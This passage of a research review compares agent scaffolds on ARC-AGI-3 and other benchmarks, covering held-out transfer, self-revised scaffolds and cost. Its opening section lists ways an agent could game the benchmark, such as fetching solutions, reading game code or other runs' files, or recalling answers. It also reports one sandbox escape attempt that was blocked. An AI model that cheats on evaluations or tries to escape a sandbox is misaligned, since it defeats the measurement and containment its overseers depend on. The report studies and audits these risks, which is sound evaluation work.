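### Whether the agents could reach the answers

An agent that can run code might find a solution to a public game without learning to play it. It could download someone else's moves, read the game's code, or look at files left by another attempt. Its model might also remember a solution from training.

Furgale and colleagues took the most care over this. They blocked the agents' internet access, isolated each piece of code the model ran, and replaced the games' names with meaningless labels. They then searched the run's records for leaks. None of 13,335 log files contained a real game name, no agent had read a game's source code or another game's files, and the safeguards had stopped the one attempt to escape. Both models' training data also predates March 2026. The paper on Schema describes no such audit.

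A simpler set-up called arc-code scored 96.2% on the public games with plain Claude Code. Kai (2026), in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, tried to reproduce this result with a different method. Kai is an AI assistant that ran the experiment and wrote it up for its owner, Daniel Miessler. A fresh copy of the model, which had not seen the arc-code prompt, wrote new instructions for the agent to define what success would look like and to attach to every belief a test that could refute it. With the same model and isolation from the internet, the agents won 18 of 25 games and cleared 90% of the levels. The one-hour time limit ended the other seven games.

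Two separately written prompts both succeeded, which suggests that the exact wording isn't critical once a capable model can write code and keep notes. But Claude Code scored only 45% to 59% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, so something about the prompts, the time allowed or the model must matter. Kai doesn't name the model. Checks found no cheating in 48 recorded sessions, but Kai concedes that the model may have seen the games in training.

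That possibility is a bigger problem for some of the highest scores. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, advertises 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own scaffold, against the model's official 30.16%. The official figure is for the semi-private games, but outside developers can run only the public ones, which came out two months before Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026. The 70-point difference may therefore reflect easier and possibly familiar games as well as the scaffold. Strands Agents also mentions a score of 100% for Opus 5 in AVO, another NVIDIA scaffold, and the same doubts apply if that run used the public games.

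The competition is a stricter test because its games are fully private and the entries run offline. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes the lab's entry for an interim prize in June as a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The lab prepared its system for this type of game, and the official leaderboard is meant to discount such preparation, but the lab could not have tuned the system to the games that decided the prize.

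### Who formed the rule

The scaffolds in Schema, NVIDIA's agent and the Provider Adapter contained no rules of any particular game. The underlying model had to notice these itself, such as that a station vanishes after use or that a marker changes a symbol's colour. In MAKER's million-move Tower of Hanoi run, by contrast, people put the strategy into every prompt. Schema did give the model a general method for testing theories, but no theories about the games.

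Astra did this without being told how. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for its notes on each game. An entry such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction. Astra used the same shorthand to record how objects interacted and to plan sequences of moves. In a separate test with a code sandbox, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Schema's designers built much the same cycle into their scaffold.

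Zeng and colleagues argue that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to use their knowledge. That fits Fable 5 and Sol, whose scores rose by dozens of points when they had programs to test and search. But Astra, using the adapter, reached 99.9% on harder games with only its own memory preserved. A scaffold for testing rules may therefore be necessary for one generation of models and optional for the next.

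A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether the model found the rules itself. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won every public game and that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 96.42% by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. If the manuals explained the same games, Gemini's score mainly measures how well it follows rules that another model discovered.

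The games are also simpler than most things an agent might have to understand. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite goal, and the agent can check a theory against a complete record of past moves. Schema's replay depends on all of this. In a company or a laboratory, where records have gaps and results vary by chance, a correct rule would sometimes fail the replay, and the scaffold would need a way to decide how many failures to tolerate.

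## Whether a scaffold works on tasks it was not designed for

A scaffold can raise a model's score because the person who built it understood the tasks. AutoGen's developers added common-sense knowledge about household chores that the model lacked, and MAKER's prompts contained a complete strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. These gains were real, but people did part of the reasoning. The same objection applies to high scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games, because a scaffold's designers could play those games first.

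### What held-out tasks can show

Designers can't write hints for a task they have never seen, so held-out tasks help to separate a general method from knowledge of particular tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measure an adaptation gap:

G = (gain on development tasks) − (gain on held-out tasks).

They use G, the gain on games the designer studied minus the gain on new ones, to compare successive versions of a scaffold, but it works just as well for comparing a scaffold with none. If a scaffold adds 30 points on the studied games and 25 on the new ones, G is 5 and most of the gain carries over. If it adds only 2 points on the new games, much of the gain on the studied games came from the designer's knowledge of them. Comparing gains instead of raw scores also accounts for differences in difficulty between the two sets of games.

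Testing a scaffold on held-out games from the same benchmark can still fail to show whether it works on other kinds of tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes knowledge of particular games from knowledge of what its games have in common. For example, a designer might tell the agent that later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. That advice would also help on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but perhaps nowhere else, and only testing on a different benchmark would show this.

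### The Duke scaffold test

In early testing, the foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds aimed at the games LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold. The foundation concluded that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder likewise described the 97.1% as a result on a "known environment".

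Neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three target games. The foundation describes TR87 as unseen, so the 97-point gain on that game is an example of transfer. The scaffold helped greatly on one new game and not at all on another. Calculating the adaptation gap would require the gains on the three target games and on all the others, but the foundation reports only these two results.

Most other scaffolds also do badly on BP35. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the newer Opus 4.8 in four scaffolds, and its scores ranged from 0.8% to 8.8% on BP35 and from 0.6% to 100% on TR87. The failure on BP35 is therefore probably due more to the game's difficulty than to a scaffold fitted too closely to other games. A single result on TR87 is also weak evidence, because scores on that game vary so much between scaffolds.

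The foundation's test does support its second conclusion, that trouble reading the grid or formatting actions did not hold Opus 4.6 back. The model nearly mastered TR87 through the same interface once it had a suitable scaffold.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Duke team, describes a scaffold that records every action and the resulting board in a log, which a coding agent then searches. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% over all 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game. Adding the log raised the score of each of the three models tested by 16 to 21 points. The log was useful only with code. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could read the log but not search it or run programs, 24.0% with the usual coding tools but no log, and 41.2% with both.

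The games were public by then, so these are not held-out results. Still, PRO-LONG's prompt is only about 30 lines long, which leaves little room for hints about the games. A rival scaffold with about 600 lines of instructions scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 and used almost six times as many tokens as PRO-LONG.

Fox and colleagues also tried the log on NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. Each agent played the same dungeon five times, and those with a log kept it between attempts. GPT-5.6's best score in five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, an open model, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. The log made little difference on the first attempt, when it held nothing from earlier ones. NetHack was a new task for the scaffold, but the models had probably learned its rules in training.

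Hidden games also provide some evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the entry that won the competition's June prize as similar to the Duke scaffold. The entry's developers at Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made their small model play worse. The developer in third place got his best result with all his extra components switched off. He also found that scores on the public games were a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones, which is a better reason to distrust public scores than the result on BP35.

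### Scaffolds that models build for themselves

Lehmann and Vahdati automated most of the scaffold design. They ran a model in OpenCode, a general coding scaffold, and gave it documentation for the games and a program for calling itself, but no strategy or example solution. The model wrote a complete ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, played five games with it, read the records and scores, and revised the scaffold. It then did this a second time. The researchers ran every version on twenty other public games, whose results the model never saw.

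They repeated the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 lineages of three versions each. The first versions averaged 24.5% on the held-out games and ranged from 0% to 97.1%. GPT-6 Astra built the best scaffolds, while none of Claude Sonnet 5's reached 1%.

Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the revisions may have had no general benefit. The adaptation gap, which is the difference between the two gains, was 5.6 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 9.8. Held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12.

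Some single revisions changed scores substantially. In one lineage, GPT-5.6 Sol reworked its action limits, memory and observations in a single revision, and its held-out score rose from 29.2% to 53.6%. In another, Sol replaced a chain of linked responses with separate calls and short notes, which cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game but lowered the score from 44.0% to 22.0%. The change discarded much of Sol's earlier reasoning, which was also the problem with the official scaffold.

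The models could keep a version unchanged but never did, and each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead chose the version in each lineage that scored best on the five development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68. This rule kept the first version in nine lineages and reduced the number that got worse from 12 to 5. Even perfect selection would have gained only 6.1 points. The models were therefore better at proposing changes than at deciding which to keep. But the researchers thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test.

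Scaffolds that people steered did far better. Tycho, which Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague, scored 100% on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. At the same reasoning effort, the model's own revised scaffolds averaged 40.0% on the twenty held-out games. Tycho's developers used the full public set when choosing its policy, so the 60-point difference can't be attributed to human insight alone. Tycho also made roughly 600 to 1,060 model calls per game, compared with 14 to 18 for Opus's own scaffolds. Opus's scaffolds may have made so few calls partly because the instructions told the models to use inference economically.

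### One instruction on three kinds of task

Researchers can also try to improve a scaffold without fitting it to any one task. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran the same Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3, mazes and command-line work. The baseline prompt told the agent to continue until it had finished. The alternative told it to stop and report whenever it hit a problem or was unsure. A short program, rather than a person, then reminded the agent of its goal, suggested rereading the task description if needed, and told it to carry on.

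Rodionov compared both versions with a scaffold he had designed for ARC-AGI-3. He also tested the stop-and-report agent with one game-specific addition, a program that restarts the level after the agent loses. The ARC-AGI-3 scores were:

| Model and effort | Baseline (%) | Stop and report (%) | With automatic restart (%) | ARC-AGI-3 scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
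| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The general instruction added 1.4 to 7.3 points, while the specialised scaffold beat the baseline by 8 to 26. The specialised scaffold added the fewest points to the strongest configuration, which had the least left to gain. But it recovered a larger share of the points that better models were missing. It recovered 79% for Sol at maximum effort and 35% for GPT-5.5 at high effort.

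The specialised scaffold contained no rules or solutions for any game. It sorted the records by level and attempt, required the agent to write an account of the game, and handled restarts. The general agent had the same information and could have organised its work this way. Its task description included an instruction to restart after losing, but having a program handle restarts still closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one. A designer can therefore help an agent by making it work more reliably, without adding knowledge about the task.

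Extra computation may explain part of each of these gains. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised scaffold used nearly seven times as many tokens as the baseline, weighted roughly by price. With Sol at maximum effort, it used 1.7 times as many.

Rodionov developed the stop-and-report instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so the mazes are a fairer test of it. AGI Maze gives the agent the rules but hides the map. An agent that solves a maze in *a* steps scores min(1, (0.7*m*/*a*)²), where *m* is a reference budget of steps. If the budget is 100, a solution in 70 steps scores 100% and one in 140 scores 25%.

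On 106 mazes, the instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, with changes ranging from −0.2 to +5.2 points. Using it cost 7% to 40% more. In half the comparisons, the agent first worked through seven tutorial mazes with visible maps. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores with both prompts, raised Sol's at extra-high effort and had mixed effects on Sol's at maximum effort. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, the instruction changed scores by −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no consistent direction.

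### Changing the scaffold or trying again

Software that improves a scaffold automatically has to try many tasks many times. The old scaffold might have solved some of the same tasks if given another attempt. To separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of extra attempts, Wang and colleagues gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench, starting from the same simple scaffold. The table averages results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, the methods could use each task's tests, and a task counts as solved if any attempt passed.

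| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold revised for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A scaffold revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When tests are available, most of the apparent 11-point gain from revising one scaffold for all tasks came from having several attempts. Five attempts with the original scaffold scored higher than revising it did, and a single attempt with a revised scaffold averaged only 69.7%.

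The team then revised the scaffold using 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% before and after the revision. Each task is worth about 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, where one agent could rewrite its memory, instructions and tools while it played and the control kept a fixed scaffold. Both had a budget of 2,000 actions per game, though the agent that rewrote its scaffold may have used more tokens. Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% with the changing scaffold and 43.3% with the fixed one, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2% and 21.1%. When only memory could change, Opus scored 59.3% and Terra 25.9%, so the new tools and instructions mattered as well.

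The fixed mechanism that let the agent revise its scaffold worked across games, but these gains don't show that a scaffold revised for one game works on the next, because each game had its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games left more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, where a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most tasks that the models can solve. The games also give frequent feedback, which makes it easier to see whether a new tool helps.

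### Schema in other unfamiliar worlds

Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema, their scaffold for writing a game's rules as a program, on DiG-bench. In this set of text games, the player has to discover the rules and how to win. Short strings of letters, numbers and symbols represent the state, so advice about coloured grids would not help. In one game, the player tests strings against a hidden rule and then classifies new ones, losing a life for each mistake.

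GPT-6 Astra won this many of the 21 public games:

| Reasoning effort | Basic scaffold | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

At medium effort, Schema also reduced the number of lives lost from 96 to 34. Across all three effort settings, it cost $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic scaffold, so higher spending per level does not explain the result. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would come from any scaffold that can write and run code. At maximum effort, the basic scaffold had only two games left to win, so Schema's advantage there is weak evidence of how much it would help on harder games.

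The comparison on MazeBench was stricter because the control was Codex, which can also run code. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 10,000 actions, Astra had visited 95 rooms with either Schema or Codex. After 20,673 actions, it had visited 133 rooms and collected 30 gems with Schema, compared with 113 rooms and 23 gems with Codex. The two scaffolds used a similar number of tokens. With Schema, Astra went on to reach 33 gems and 139 rooms in a 36-hour run. The median among the 50 best human players on the leaderboard was 29 gems and about 137 rooms.

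The record of the run shows one way Schema helped. Astra worked out early on that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, after the scaffold had summarised the conversation at least 20 times, Astra reached a new ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program, which still contained the sliding rule, and found a 38-action route that worked exactly as predicted. But this was one long run in one world, and both new benchmarks resemble ARC-AGI-3 in having hidden rules that an agent can test by experiment, so the results don't show whether Schema would help with a legal document or a large software project.

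### What would count as a general scaffold

It is reasonable to expect a general scaffold to help on the kinds of task its designer predicted, without doing harm on others. It doesn't have to help with everything. A better memory, for example, should make no difference to a question that fits on one page. The designer should finalize the scaffold's code and instructions before seeing the test tasks, which should include several that have little in common. The scaffold should also beat the same model given an equal budget for a simpler method, such as repeated attempts.

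None of these scaffolds has passed all of these tests. Rodionov's agent ran unchanged on three kinds of task, but its gains came at a higher cost. PRO-LONG and Schema each helped in more than one family of games, which is good evidence that they do more than encode tricks for ARC-AGI-3. The Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves, contains the least task-specific knowledge, so its 37-point gain for Astra on hidden games is hard to attribute to a designer's understanding of those games.

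### Credit when the model writes the scaffold

If a model writes a tool while it works on a problem, the tool is part of its solution, much like its notes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8% to 100% on the game TR87 when it could write its own tools and instructions. A person had decided that the agent could change its scaffold, but the model had to work out what the game required. The objection about the designer's insight is therefore much weaker here.

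Some human help remains even then. People built OpenCode, decided which records the models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study would receive after each round, and supplied the rule for choosing among versions. That rule added 1.7 points over always using the last version. The models may also have learned scaffold designs from their training data, and some may have seen the public games there. Twenty games gave a model no feedback for its revisions, but they may still have been in its training data.

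When the same model writes and uses a scaffold, a low score doesn't show which job it did badly. Lehmann and Vahdati had some models play with scaffolds that other models had built. Terra and another weak player, GPT-5.6 Luna, still scored poorly with scaffolds built by Sol, so their own play limited their scores. Scores with scaffolds built by Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero even when Sol was the player, so the scaffolds were the problem in that case.

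Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% on the held-out public games with scaffolds it had built itself. ARC Prize recorded an even higher score on the harder semi-private games with only the Provider Adapter, which adds very little scaffolding. Most of Astra's skill at these games therefore seems to come from the model itself, whoever writes the scaffold.
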